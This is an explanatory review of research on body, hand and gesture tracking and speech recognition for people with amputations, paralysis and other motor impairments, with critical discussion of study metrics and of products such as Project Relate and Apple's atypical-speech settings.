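Du and colleagues collected 313 videos from Paralympic archives and YouTube, showing 398 people with amputations, limb differences from birth or prosthetic limbs. About half wore a prosthesis. The researchers used video because a hidden limb can look the same as a missing one in a single image.

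The researchers added eight points to the 17 body points in COCO, for limbs that end above or below each elbow and each knee. The new points mark the end of the person's own limb, not the prosthesis. Two annotators and a para-athletics classifier, who assesses athletes' impairments for competition, decided which of the 25 points applied to each person.

The standard score for body trackers is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted joints lie close to the positions that annotators marked. By this score, the people in the videos seem to be at no disadvantage. Du and colleagues tested 20 model versions trained only on COCO, and 16 of them scored higher on the new videos than on COCO's own test images.

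The images differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that missing limbs make tracking easier. More importantly, the score ignores absent joints, so a model that draws a complete arm on someone without one is not penalized for the extra wrist.

Du and colleagues therefore introduced Limb-specific Confidence Consistency (LiCC). It checks whether the model is more confident in a point that exists than in the points that can't exist alongside it:

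$$\text{LiCC}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf{1}\left(s_i>\max_{j\in M(i)}s_j\right)$$

Here $V$ is the set of limb points that the person has and that lie within the image, $s_i$ is the model's confidence in point $i$, and $M(i)$ is the set of points that $i$ rules out. The function $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it isn't. For example, if someone's left arm ends below the elbow, the end of the arm should have a higher confidence than the left wrist. A model that gives the end 0.6 and the wrist 0.7 fails this comparison, however accurately it placed the end.

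The table shows five of the 20 versions. The last two columns are for models that the researchers trained further on their own videos.

| Model | Precision on COCO | Precision on the new videos, COCO training only | Precision after further training | LiCC after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTPose-H | 78.8 | 81.5 | 86.3 | 73.6% |
| RTMPose-S | 71.6 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 74.1% |
| YOLOX-Pose-L | 71.2 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 67.7% |
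| DEKR (smaller version) | 68.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 55.2% |
| ViPNAS | 69.5 | 70.2 | 78.6 | 53.8% |

Precision scores on the new videos aren't directly comparable between the models trained only on COCO, which had to find 17 points, and the others, which had to find 25. A separate metric is useful because models with similar precision can differ in how well they distinguish points that exist from points that don't. ViPNAS is much worse at this than RTMPose-S, though their precision is close. Du and colleagues describe many of the LiCC scores as about 60%, but 18 of the 20 lie between 65% and 75%.

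A model can score highly on LiCC without detecting a missing hand. When a person with one arm that ends below the elbow is fully in view, the metric makes eight comparisons, and only one tests whether the model detected the missing hand. A model that always gave the ordinary joint higher confidence would get that comparison wrong and still score 87.5%. The tested models scored lower than this, so they probably also gave high confidence to residual ends on complete limbs. Separate scores for residual and complete limbs would distinguish these two errors.

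A model can learn to locate the end of a residual limb. After training on the new videos, ViTPose-H had an average precision of 84.2 for the eight added points that mark residual limb ends, slightly below its 86.7 for the ordinary joints. Adding COCO's images of typical bodies to the training data improved results for ordinary joints but lowered the score for residual limb ends to 82.2, so such images are not a substitute for images of people with missing limbs.

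Two models that combine neighboring video frames did much worse, even after training on the same videos. They scored about 70 to 82 on ordinary joints outside the head, but at most 1.6 on the ends of residual arms and 17.3 on the ends of residual legs. Du and colleagues attribute this to how the models use earlier frames. The models are designed to fill in a limb that is briefly hidden, so they may add a complete arm at the start of a clip and keep it there. This is plausible, and examples of the failures fit it. But the researchers scored the video models one joint at a time and the image models by a different procedure, so the size of the gap between the two types is uncertain.

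### Filling in missing fingers

*Inclusive Hand Pose Estimation via Topology-Aware Distillation and Progressive Kinematic Reasoning* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents InsHaPE, a system that always outputs a complete hand, with plausible positions for the absent joints, rather than marking where a finger ends. It does this because interfaces such as OpenXR, a standard for virtual and augmented reality, require a position for every joint. Existing apps can therefore use the output without changes.

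No public dataset paired images of hands with amputated fingers with joint positions, so Zhou and colleagues simulated one from NYU, a collection of depth images in which each pixel records a distance from the camera. They fitted a 3D model to each hand and selected each finger for amputation with a probability of one half. Two thirds of the selected fingers lost only the tip, and the others lost more. They always removed segments from the tip toward the palm, since a person can't lose the middle of a finger and keep the end. They then rendered the altered hand as a new depth image.

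The resulting dataset, IncNYU, has 7,275 training images, a fifth of which show amputations, and 8,252 test images, all of which show amputations. Because every hand was originally complete, the researchers know where each removed joint would have been.

InsHaPE learns from pairs of images. A "teacher" network trained on complete hands processes the original image, while a "student" network processes the same hand with parts of its fingers removed. Training pushes the student's internal description of each joint toward the teacher's. One part of the training objective compares how the joints relate to each other:

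$$L_{\text{topo}}=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left\lVert (t_i-t_j)-(s_i-s_j)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the teacher's and the student's vectors for joint $i$. This term is zero if the two vectors differ by the same offset at every joint, so it penalizes the student only for errors in the relations between joints.

InsHaPE then works outward from the wrist. It predicts each joint from the position of the previous joint along the finger and from features of the image:

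$$\hat{p}_k=G(\hat{p}_{\pi(k)},u_k)$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the previous joint, $u_k$ contains the image features and $G$ is a small neural network. A missing fingertip leaves no trace in the image, but the knuckle below it may be visible and limits where the tip could have been.

The table compares InsHaPE with HandDAGT, the strongest earlier system in most of the tests. The numbers are mean joint position errors in millimeters.

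| Training | Test | HandDAGT | InsHaPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hands | Complete hands | 7.12 | 7.07 |
| Complete hands | Simulated amputations | 18.47 | 17.44 |
| Including simulated amputations | Simulated amputations | 11.49 | 8.00 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize the rise from the first row to the last, which is 4.37 mm for HandDAGT and 0.93 mm for InsHaPE. But these rows differ in more than missing fingers. The training set with simulated amputations has only a tenth as many images as the original, and InsHaPE also had the teacher and the matching images of complete hands.

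When the researchers gave HandDAGT the same teacher and paired images, its error fell to 8.18 mm. Learning from a teacher therefore accounts for about 95% of the improvement from 11.49 to 8.00 mm. Working outward from the wrist contributes much less. Removing the previous joint's position from the calculation raised the error for absent joints from 13.55 to 14.08 mm and barely changed it for the others.

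The effect of simulated amputation also depends heavily on the dataset. On MSRA, another collection of depth images, HandDAGT's error rose only from 6.38 to 6.74 mm and InsHaPE's from 5.52 to 5.77 mm. The large increase on NYU is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy a real user with missing fingers would lose.

The simulated images are also limited because they show typical hands with parts deleted. They don't capture the varied shapes of real residual fingers or the different ways people may move after losing part of a hand. Because each finger is selected with a probability of one half, the average simulated hand has lost parts of two or three fingers. The error for absent joints measures how well a system predicts where a lost finger would have been, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no such position exists for a real person.

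They therefore tested gestures instead. A simple recognizer identified five gestures (thumb up, pinch, open hand, fist and victory) from distances between joints. They tried it with both trackers on 18 students, with and without a mask over one finger, and on three men with partly missing fingers.

| Participants | HandDAGT | InsHaPE |
|---|---|---|
| Students, complete hand | 60.9% | 74.2% |
| Students, one finger masked | 45.1% | 56.7% |
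| Men with partly missing fingers | 44.0% | 58.7% |

All three men did better with InsHaPE. If each made every gesture five times, as the students did, the improvement amounts to 11 more correct gestures out of 75. Each tracker ran in a separate session, so some of the difference could come from how the men performed the gestures in each session.

InsHaPE improved accuracy about as much for the students with complete hands as for the men. The gap between the groups was 16.9 percentage points with HandDAGT and 15.5 with InsHaPE. Masking a finger lowered the students' accuracy by 15.8 points with HandDAGT and 17.5 with InsHaPE. InsHaPE is clearly more useful, but these results give little reason to think that it reduces the disparity. An accuracy of 58.7% is still far too low for everyday use, since about two gestures in five would fail.

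### Impaired hands with all their joints

*Impact of Hand Impairment and Occlusions on Hand Pose Estimation Accuracy* (Manzone, Szymanowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. The study compared 13 people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, which weaken or paralyze the hands, with 15 uninjured people. Everyone wore a HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset, while picking up a block, a credit card and a marble. The researchers tested the headset's own tracker and four others on video from the headset.

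The average error was about 13 mm, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.38). That alone doesn't prove that the groups are equal, but the averages for different people varied by only about 1 mm, so a group difference much larger than that would probably have shown up. This is good evidence that the trackers worked about equally well across the groups for the hands and frames that the researchers analyzed.

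WildHands, one of the five trackers, had larger errors for people with more impaired hands, with a difference of about 4 mm between the most and least impaired. Manzone and colleagues tested five correlations, and this one's p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for that number of tests, so the result is at most a reason to repeat the test with more people.

A bigger concern is which hands and frames the analysis included. The researchers excluded two more people with spinal cord injuries, who could not keep their hands, or a cube used to calibrate the cameras, in view for most of the frames. The cube matters only in an experiment, but a headset can't track hands that are not in view of its cameras. The two averaged 7 out of 30 on a grasping test. The other participants scored from 4 to 30, so the study did include some people with severe impairments.

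Manzone and colleagues also kept only 38% of the frames (60,128 of 159,167). They dropped frames in which fewer than two cameras gave a usable view of the hand, and frames with unusually large movements or sudden changes in the apparent length of a finger. These rules remove many tracking mistakes, but they could also remove frames that show a spasm. The 38% is for both groups together. If the filters removed more of the difficult frames from people with impaired hands, the remaining frames would understate any disparity. MediaPipe, one of the tested trackers, also detected no hand in about 22% of the kept frames, and those failures don't count toward its average error.

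The reference positions are another weakness, because they also came from pose estimators. MediaPipe found the hand in videos from five cameras around the table, another model located the joints, and the researchers combined the views to calculate 3D positions. Requiring at least two cameras catches many errors. But if the estimators misplaced a curled finger in the same way from every angle, the reference would be wrong, and a tracker that made the same mistake would seem accurate. Markers on the joints would have given an independent reference, though they could have hidden parts of the hand or interfered with the trackers.

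Finally, the researchers moved each predicted hand to fit the reference as closely as possible before measuring the error. This makes sense for comparing hand shape, which matters most for recognizing a pinch or a fist. But if a tracker placed the whole hand 5 cm too far to the left, the measured error would not increase, even though the user would miss a virtual button.

Two earlier studies used markers and also found no group difference. *Accuracy of Video-Based Hand Tracking for People With Upper-Body Disabilities* (Portnova-Fahreeva, Yamagami and colleagues, 2024) tested Leap, a small infrared camera that tracks hands above a table. *The effect of depth data and upper limb impairment* (Boudreault-Morales, Marquez-Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions each of two arm-tracking models.

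| | HoloLens 2 study | Leap study | Upper-limb study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired group | 13 people with spinal cord injuries | 10 people with various conditions | 12 people who had had a stroke |
| Control group | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Joints tracked | Hand and fingers | Hand and fingers | Shoulders, elbows and wrists |
| Reference | Pose estimators, several cameras | Markers | Markers |
| Limits on who took part | Hands had to stay in view | Had to be able to touch fingertips and spread fingers | Limited to a middle range of self-reported arm use |

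The Leap study has the better reference for fingers, but its entry requirement excluded many people for whom tracking might fail. The researchers also repeated faulty attempts, and they compared the two systems only when both were tracking the hand. A researcher supported the arms of one participant who was too weak to hold their hands above the camera, which wouldn't happen in ordinary use.

Leap wasn't very accurate for either group. Average errors ranged from 10 to 80 mm across participants and were largest at the index finger. Portnova-Fahreeva and colleagues measured the errors separately along each axis and did not refit the hand in every frame, so they aren't comparable with the 13 mm figure from the HoloLens 2 study.

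In the upper-limb study, Boudreault-Morales and colleagues found no significant difference for any version of either model (all p > 0.36), even though the last stage of training used recordings of only two uninjured people. The surroundings affected accuracy far more than the impairment did. When the researchers tested the 3D model on a dataset filmed in an unfamiliar room, its error exceeded 460 mm. Training it on recordings from that room reduced the error to below 80 mm for two of the four versions. The study did not track fingers, so it provides little evidence about hand gestures.

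Other results for headsets are mixed. Manzone and colleagues cite a study in which the HoloLens 2 measured finger tapping accurately for uninjured people but not for people with Parkinson's disease. They also cite a study in which Meta's Quest 2 accurately tracked the position and speed of stroke survivors' hands, both affected and unaffected.

These findings are consistent with the failures with missing limbs, because a weak or stiff hand may take unusual positions but still has every joint the tracker is built to locate. However, accurate tracking doesn't guarantee that a gesture works. If a user can bring their thumb and index finger only to within 3 cm of each other, an app that requires 2 cm will reject the pinch even if the tracker locates both fingertips perfectly.

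### Synthetic images of wheelchair users

A wheelchair can hide its user's hips and legs from the camera, even though the user may have all their joints, and few training images show people in wheelchairs. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) found that a standard body tracker sometimes placed a shin on a wheel or on a hand, and failed to detect one wheelchair dancer at all.

The researchers tried to fix this with synthetic images. They took 100 recorded movements of people without wheelchairs and had a model generate 100 similar movements from text descriptions. They fixed each figure's legs to a virtual wheelchair, allowing only small random leg movements, and let the arms and upper body follow the original motion. A game engine then placed figures with varied bodies and clothes in front of different backgrounds. Each finished dataset had 70,000 images, and the software provided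 the exact position of every joint, so nobody had to label the images.

The researchers fine-tuned the tracker on these images and tested it on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos. The table gives average precision. A "loose" match requires the predicted box around a person to overlap the correct one by at least 50%, and a "strict" match by at least 75%.

| Task | Before | After |
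|---|---|---|
| Detecting the person, overall | 35.2 | 69.5 |
| Detecting the person, loose match | 71.5 | 90.8 |
| Detecting the person, strict match | 28.5 | 82.8 |
| Locating the joints, overall | 63.1 | 67.9 |

The overall detection score almost doubled, and much of the gain came from drawing the box around the whole person. The original tracker had often cut part of the person off, but it already scored 71.5 for loose matches, so the higher overall score doesn't mean that the tracker found twice as many wheelchair users.

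Joint positions improved less, and not for every joint. The share of ankles that the tracker placed correctly rose from about 44% to 78%, while the share of hips fell from about 80% to 65%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the wheelchair hiding the hips, but it hid them from the original tracker too, so this can't be the full explanation. Differences between the hip positions marked in the synthetic data and those marked by human annotators may also have contributed.

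The improvement came from including wheelchairs in the synthetic images. When the researchers fine-tuned the same tracker on synthetic images of people without wheelchairs, detection fell to 31.0 and joint precision to 53.3. All the test images show wheelchair users, so the study measures how much tracking improved for them, but not how far it still lags behind tracking for other people.

Thirteen wheelchair users, all with spinal cord injuries, rated how easy each movement was for them and how often they made it. The researchers then removed the lowest-rated 10% of the generated movements. This gave a joint precision of 65.5, compared with 65.2 after removing 10% at random. The difference is too small to show that the ratings improved the tracker. The ratings also showed how much ability varies, as two participants whose spinal injuries were higher up than the others' rated more of the movements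 as difficult.

The fine-tuned tracker also learned to associate wheelchairs with legs. It added legs to wheelchair users who had no lower limbs, and it sometimes detected a person in an empty wheelchair. The synthetic figures used for training all had four limbs, so fine-tuning corrected the mismatch for wheelchair use but reinforced the one for missing limbs.

Huang and colleagues asked two wheelchair users with amputations what a tracker should do. Both wanted a skeleton that matched their own body, and both suggested a settings panel where users could mark an amputation. One thought the skeleton should adapt to include artificial limbs, while the other wanted users to be able to turn this on or off. Marking an amputation would remove the need to infer whether a limb is missing or hidden, but it would help only if the developer had also trained the tracker to use that setting.

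## Personal gestures and muscle-signal input

People who can't pinch or swipe can't use a device that responds only to those movements, however accurate its recognizer is. Researchers have tried to solve this by letting people choose their own movements and by reading muscle activity, even when it produces no visible movement. A newer method alters the camera image so that an existing recognizer responds to whatever movement the person can make.

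### Gestures that people choose

In *How Do People with Limited Movement Personalize Upper-Body Gestures?*, Yamagami, Portnova-Fahreeva and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people with upper-body motor impairments to invent a gesture for each of ten functions, such as "zoom in" and "delete". Thirteen had spinal cord injuries, and the others had conditions such as muscular dystrophy and essential tremor. Participants could use any part of the upper body except the face and eyes.

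Many of the 250 gestures would be hard for ordinary devices to detect. People made about half of them with an arm resting on the armrest or barely lifted from it, while many recognizers are designed for a hand raised in front of the chest. They made 8% with the head, neck or shoulders, which a sensor on the wrist would miss. In another 10%, they tensed their muscles without visibly moving, so a camera would detect nothing. Three people with severe weakness made most of these muscle-tensing gestures.

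Ability influenced the choices more than diagnosis did. To zoom, people who had good finger control but tired easily tended to pinch, while those with little finger movement tended to move both hands apart. One participant with a spinal cord injury mainly used a shoulder muscle, and another mainly the forearm.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of all pairs of participants who chose the same gesture. If $N$ people propose gestures for a function and these form groups of matching gestures with sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, then

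$$A=\frac{\sum_g n_g(n_g-1)/2}{N(N-1)/2}$$

For "delete", groups of 3, 4, 5 and 6 people each shared a gesture, and the other seven people each had their own. Of the 300 possible pairs of people, 34 matched, giving an agreement rate of 0.11. The rate was 0.37 for "select" and between 0.11 and 0.21 for all other commands.

Bilius, Ungurean and Vatavu found even less agreement in *Understanding Wheelchair Users’ Preferences for On-Body, In-Air, and On-Wheelchair Gestures*. Eleven wheelchair users each proposed gestures for 21 commands, and agreement averaged 1.3%, with a maximum of 5.5%, or three of the 55 pairs of participants. But the study defined agreement much more strictly, counting two gestures as the same only if people made them with the same hand, in the same place and in the same way, whereas Yamagami and colleagues treated pointing with a finger and pointing with the whole hand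 as the same gesture. Some commands, such as opening a calendar, also have no obvious gesture. Even with relaxed criteria, though, average agreement in the study by Bilius and colleagues rose to at most 4.7%.

Neither study had a control group, so low agreement alone doesn't show that impairments caused the variety. People without disabilities also disagree about mid-air gestures, with agreement scores below 0.36 in one study that Yamagami and colleagues cite. The participants' explanations are better evidence. Six of the 25 said they based their gestures on what they could do, and six wanted to use as little effort as possible.

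The wheelchair users rated their own gestures 6.83 out of 7 for ease on average, though they had only just invented them and had not used them all day. They were less sure that they would remember the gestures (5.48).

### The \$B recognizer

A system that recognizes personal gestures has to learn each one from a few examples, because the user may be the only person who makes that movement. Yamagami, Mitchell and colleagues developed \$B, which applies template matching to signals from sensors on the body (*Customized Mid-Air Gestures for Accessibility*, 2024). They tested it with 26 people who have upper-body motor disabilities and 8 who don't. The 26 have almost the same mix of diagnoses as the participants in the 2023 study, so most of them probably took part in both.

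Each person wore 16 muscle sensors and 12 motion sensors, which together produced 88 channels of data. \$B processes them in four steps:

1. It resamples every channel to the same number of points (64 in the tests), which removes differences in speed and sampling rate.
2. It centers each channel on zero and divides all channels from one type of sensor by a single standard deviation. Scaling each channel separately would make the noise from a resting arm as large as the signal from a moving one.
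3. It applies principal component analysis to each template. This combines channels that rise and fall together into a smaller number of components (50 in the tests) and discards much of the noise.
4. It converts the new gesture to each template's components and chooses the closest template.

If $G$ is the new gesture, $T$ is a template and $U_T$ contains the template's components, the distance is

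$$d(G,T)=\sum_{i,k}\left|\left(G^{\top}U_T\right)_{ik}-\left(T^{\top}U_T\right)_{ik}\right|$$

where $i$ runs over the time points and $k$ over the components.

With ten personal gestures per person, \$B misclassified 9% of gestures on average. Its error rate fell from 22% with one template per gesture to 5% with nine. The average error rate was 17% for a neural network and 18% for a conventional classifier using features chosen by experts. Error rates did not differ significantly between people with and without disabilities. But the control group had only eight people, who were 23 years younger on average, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

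The researchers then tested five standard gestures from virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, using only templates from other people. Participants with disabilities had to be able to touch their thumb and index finger together without help, and only 10 of the 26 could.

| Recognizer | Errors, with disabilities | Errors, without disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| \$B | 34% | 23% |
| Neural network | 30% | 12% |

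These error rates leave out the 16 people who couldn't attempt the gestures. If every standard gesture counts as a failure for them, \$B's success rate for all 26 people with disabilities is about 25%, compared with 77% for the control group. With personal gestures, all 26 could take part, and the success rate was about 90%.

Personal gestures are clearly better for people who can't pinch. \$B was also more accurate with personal gestures for people who can pinch, but the reason is less clear because the two tests differed in both the gestures and whose templates \$B used. The researchers recorded each standard gesture ten times per person and have released their data. Testing these recordings against templates from the same person would show how much of the improvement comes from using people's own examples and how much from letting them choose the movement.

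### From muscle activity to a command

Surface electromyography (sEMG) can detect an attempted movement that is too weak to see. Nerve cells in the spinal cord make muscles contract, and some of their connections to muscles may survive a spinal cord injury. If they do, electrodes can record a faint signal when the person tries to bend a wrist, even if the wrist doesn't visibly move.

Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, describe a system that turns such signals into commands for a household robot. The user wears a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. The software filters out slow drift and interference from the power supply, then takes an 80-millisecond slice of the signal every 40 milliseconds. For each electrode, it calculates the strength of the signal as

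$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}v_t^2}$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the voltages in the slice. The result is an 8-by-16 map of muscle activity, which a small neural network classifies much as it would classify an image. Turning the palm up and bending the wrist produce different patterns, even if the hand stays still.

The software averages the network's probabilities over time and treats any prediction with less than 75% confidence as rest. The robot moves only if at least 6 of the last 11 predictions agree, which takes 240 to 440 milliseconds.

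### Meta's wristband

The usual difficulty with sEMG is that signals differ so much between people. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) trained separate gesture models for 100 people. For 98% of them, the model trained on their own recordings outperformed every model trained on someone else's. Meta's solution was to train shared models on data from many people, up to 6,627 depending on the task.

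The resulting wristband has 48 electrode pins and works for new users without calibration. The researchers tested it on three groups of people with no meaningful experience with it. Seventeen people moved a cursor by bending the wrist, 24 made finger pinches and thumb movements, and 20 wrote in the air. Everyone completed every trial, although some needed coaching. In the gesture test, the wristband detected the requested action 89–95% of the time, depending on the gesture. People made 0.88 gestures a second, compared with 1.45 for a different group using a game controller.

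These tests almost certainly did not include people with motor impairments as a group, because Kaifosh and Reardon write that the models were trained on able-bodied participants and that it is unclear whether they will work for clinical populations. The wristband results are therefore good evidence that a shared model can handle normal differences between people, but not that it can handle paralysis, tremor or spasms.

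Meta has supported separate studies of people with impairments. Meta's *A Look at Our Surface EMG Research Focused on Equity and Accessibility* reports that people with spinal cord injuries used its prototypes for games and screen navigation on their first day of training. It also describes work with people who have tremor. The results sound promising, but Meta gives no error rates, so readers can't compare them with results for able-bodied users.

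Personalization might help people whose signals differ from the training data. With a handwriting model trained on 6,400 people, 20 minutes of recordings from a new user reduced the median error rate by 16%, and people with the highest error rates gained the most. But the group was mostly or entirely able-bodied, so even its unusual signals may not resemble those of people with motor impairments. Adapting the model to one person usually made it worse for others, as with personalized speech recognizers.

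### A smaller gesture set for a weaker hand

Yang and colleagues instead chose the gestures to suit the signals. They screened two men with cervical spinal cord injuries. One of them, a 39-year-old with complete motor and sensory quadriplegia, tried 23 movements, from which the researchers chose five classes: rest, bending the wrist forward or back, and turning the palm up or down. He then used the robot at home for 12 days.

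His left hand produced clear signals, with an average accuracy of 90.9%. For the right hand, average precision (the share of predictions of a gesture that were correct) was 76.6%. After five days, the researchers reduced the right hand's set from five gestures to three, and accuracy was 98.0%.

Some increase was inevitable, because choosing among three options is easier than choosing among five. A standard formula from research on brain–computer interfaces allows a fairer comparison. With $N$ gestures and accuracy $P$, the information in each gesture is

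$$B=\log_2 N+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

The formula assumes that the user makes all the gestures equally often and that errors are spread evenly. If the 76.6% is treated as an accuracy, five gestures carry about 1.07 bits each and three carry about 1.42. The smaller set therefore probably let the user communicate more information per gesture with the right hand, even though it had fewer commands.

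The user could control the robot with these gestures, but slowly. Over the 12 days he completed 11 tasks, including drinking from a cup and fetching a drink from another room, each taking about 2 to 13 minutes. His time on the cup task fell by about 33 seconds per day during the final week. Because he had so few gestures, he had to switch between three modes to control the wheels, arm, gripper and wrist.

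He could switch modes with both hands or by voice, and he used voice commands to turn gesture control of the robot on and off. Whisper large-v3 transcribed these commands, but it gets more than half the words wrong when the speaker has severe dysarthria. Someone with both quadriplegia and severe dysarthria would therefore need another way to turn gesture control off.

This study can't show how well Meta's wristband would work for people with quadriplegia, because Yang and colleagues did not test the wristband or the model that Meta had trained on thousands of people. They trained two networks on the two men's own signals and compared them offline. The network with a design adapted from Meta's was 79.9% accurate, about the same as the 81.5% for the simpler network that the home system used.

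### Altering the image for an unchanged recognizer

Some people with motor impairments control devices with their faces. The recognizers usually detect standard facial movements called action units, such as raising the corners of the mouth, and may miss a weak or one-sided smile. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people with motor impairments for *AdaptaFace*, and one said the technology missed their expressions unless they exaggerated them, "which is tiring".

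AdaptaFace changes the image that the recognizer receives and leaves the recognizer itself unchanged. The user chooses or records a gesture and links it to a command. AdaptaFace then assigns the gesture to one of the recognizer's existing outputs. For example, a slight movement of one side of the mouth could stand for a full smile.

During use, AdaptaFace describes each video frame with eight numbers that measure the activity of different action units. It compares the last $W$ frames, $a_1,\dots,a_W$, with each recorded gesture, $r_1,\dots,r_W$:

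$$D=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\lVert a_i-r_i\rVert,\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

If the highest similarity $s$ is above a threshold, AdaptaFace makes small changes to the pixels that push the recognizer toward the assigned output. Researchers normally study such changes, called adversarial perturbations, as a way to fool image recognizers. In the usual form of the technique, the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ is

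$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

where $y$ is the desired output, $L$ measures how far the model's output is from it, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. The model $f$ is a proxy, a stand-in for the recognizer that lets the software calculate which pixels to change.

Sixteen people with motor impairments, the group the system is meant for, tried four tasks with and without this help. Task completion rose from 59.7% to 90.5%, so the failure rate fell by about three quarters. Average workload ratings fell from 5.61 to 4.21.

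However, the altered image may not be the main reason AdaptaFace works. AdaptaFace has to identify the user's gesture, and therefore the intended command, before it changes any pixels. It could send that command straight to the app, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is potentially simpler when the app accepts outside commands. Changing the image is useful mainly when the app accepts only the output of its own recognizer.

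In offline tests, the method's changes worked well when the same model was used to calculate and evaluate them, but less well on other recognizers. A developer would therefore need a proxy that closely resembles each app's recognizer, and an update to that recognizer might stop the changes from working.

### Setup, fatigue and false activations

The table compares the systems on what they require of users and of other software.

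| | Personal gestures (\$B) | Muscle signals (home study) | Altered image (AdaptaFace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Up to nine examples of each gesture | New recordings every day | Choosing or recording gestures |
| Physical effort | Any upper-body movement, including at rest | Attempted movements of the wrist | Facial movements |
| Protection against false activations | None built in | Confidence threshold and majority vote | Similarity threshold |
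| Output | A command that other software must accept | A command that other software must accept | An image for an existing recognizer |

Meta's wristband needs the least setup, but only for people whose signals resemble those of its able-bodied training group. In the home study, the researchers retrained the classifiers about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted or the contact between skin and electrodes had changed. The user's condition also mattered. One day, after a night without sleep, he appeared to miss several prompts during the recording. A researcher decided when to retrain, so the study doesn't show whether the user or a caregiver could have kept the system working without a researcher's help.

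Personal gestures can also become harder to recognize within a session. When people in the \$B study repeated their "rotate" gesture later in the session, \$B got it wrong 18% of the time. The error rate rose to 25% when they made the gesture larger and 28% when they made it faster. Averaged over \$B and the two other methods, the error rate in these tests was 47% for people with disabilities and 33% for people without. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but it is a reason not to assume that personal templates remove the disparity in everyday use.

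More templates would reduce errors, but recording nine examples for each of ten gestures takes 90 recordings. With one example each, a user could start after ten recordings but would get about 22 wrong commands per 100 instead of 5. It seems sensible to start with a few examples and add new ones when the user confirms that a command was right. This would spread out the work and keep the templates up to date as the person's movements change.

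Too many options can also be a burden. While developing *AdaptType*, researchers asked three people with motor impairments to set up their own way of typing in virtual reality. All three took more than an hour to go through the options and found it overwhelming. The researchers then added a language model that recommends settings based on a person's abilities.

The same sessions showed that people may be able to make a gesture but find it too tiring to use. Participants could wave a hand to select a letter, but they reported fatigue within a few attempts. The researchers replaced the wave with smaller movements that people can make with the hand resting on a desk, an armrest or their lap. Some people in the 2023 gesture study switched hands to avoid fatigue. \$B doesn't match a left-handed gesture to the same gesture made with the right hand, so these people would have to record each gesture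 with both hands. Muscle-signal input avoids large movements, but repeatedly tensing a muscle still takes effort, and fatigue changes the signal.

False activations are the least studied problem. In the \$B tests, a researcher started and stopped each recording, so the recognizer never had to distinguish gestures from ordinary movements, such as scratching one's nose. Yamagami and colleagues leave this to future work. Even a low rate of false activations could be a nuisance, because people make many more ordinary movements than gestures. Suppose someone makes 50 intended gestures and 1,000 other movements in a day. If the recognizer mistakes 1% of the other movements for commands, it will carry out 10 commands that the user didn't give, or one for every five intended gestures.

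The home study measured false positives in sessions where the user followed prompts. Averaging and majority voting reduced them from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right. This adds a delay of up to 0.44 seconds, which is reasonable when the command moves a robot near someone's face. A stricter threshold in AdaptaFace should also block more accidental expressions, but it would reject more of the user's real gestures on days when their movements vary.

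The simplest way to make personal gestures and muscle signals work with existing apps is probably for the operating system to translate them into ordinary taps or key presses. Most apps could then use them without changes, and nobody would need to build a proxy for each app's recognizer.

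## Products, consequences for users, and the law

Companies have turned a few of these remedies into products, mostly for speech. Google built an app that adapts a recognizer to one person, and Apple added settings for atypical speech and for a longer wait before Siri responds. Google's app required by far the most recording and no longer accepts new users.

### What people can use

| Product | What the user records | Who can use it |
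|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Relate | 500 phrases | Existing users only: English-speaking adults with Android devices in ten countries |
| Apple's Listen for Atypical Speech | Nothing | iPhone and iPad users |
| Apple's Vocal Shortcuts | Phrases to use as commands, up to 50 | iPhone and iPad users |
| Apple's Siri Pause Time | Nothing | Siri users |

Google invited the first testers to Project Relate in 2021. Google's *A communication tool for people with non-standard speech* lists three functions. Listen transcribes the user's speech, Repeat says it again in a synthetic voice, and Assistant passes commands to Google's voice assistant. Google later added a function for dictating into other apps.

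Users must record 500 phrases before the features of Google's Project Relate app work, which takes one to two hours according to 9to5Google's *Google’s Project Relate gets wider Play Store availability, Material You redesign* (2023). Project Euphonia, the research program behind the app, settled on 300 phrases for its own volunteers. Users can skip phrases they can't say and substitute their own, including sentences with the names of people and places they often mention.

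The user receives a recognition score of low, medium or high only after all this. Google's *Help center* warns that the app may not work well for people whose closest friends and family can't understand them, and that it becomes less useful if the user's voice is changing quickly. Google is open about these limits, but they affect many people with severe dysarthria or ALS. A provisional score after 50 phrases would keep some of them from wasting an afternoon.

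Google was still expanding Project Relate in April 2025, when Tech Edition's *Google introduces Project Relate app in Singapore* reported the launch there. Google has since closed sign-ups, though existing users can continue to use the app. It now directs people who want to contribute recordings to the Speech Accessibility Project and offers developers open-source code, but neither provides a working app for someone who is newly diagnosed.

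Apple's approach requires much less from the user. AbilityNet's *How to enable Siri to listen for atypical speech patterns* shows a single switch in Siri's accessibility settings, with no recording step. According to Speech Technology's *Apple Adds Voice Based Accessibility Features*, the feature uses on-device machine learning to improve recognition for a wider range of speech. Users can get a rough idea of how the switch affects the error rate for their own speech by reading the same 20 sentences with it off and on.

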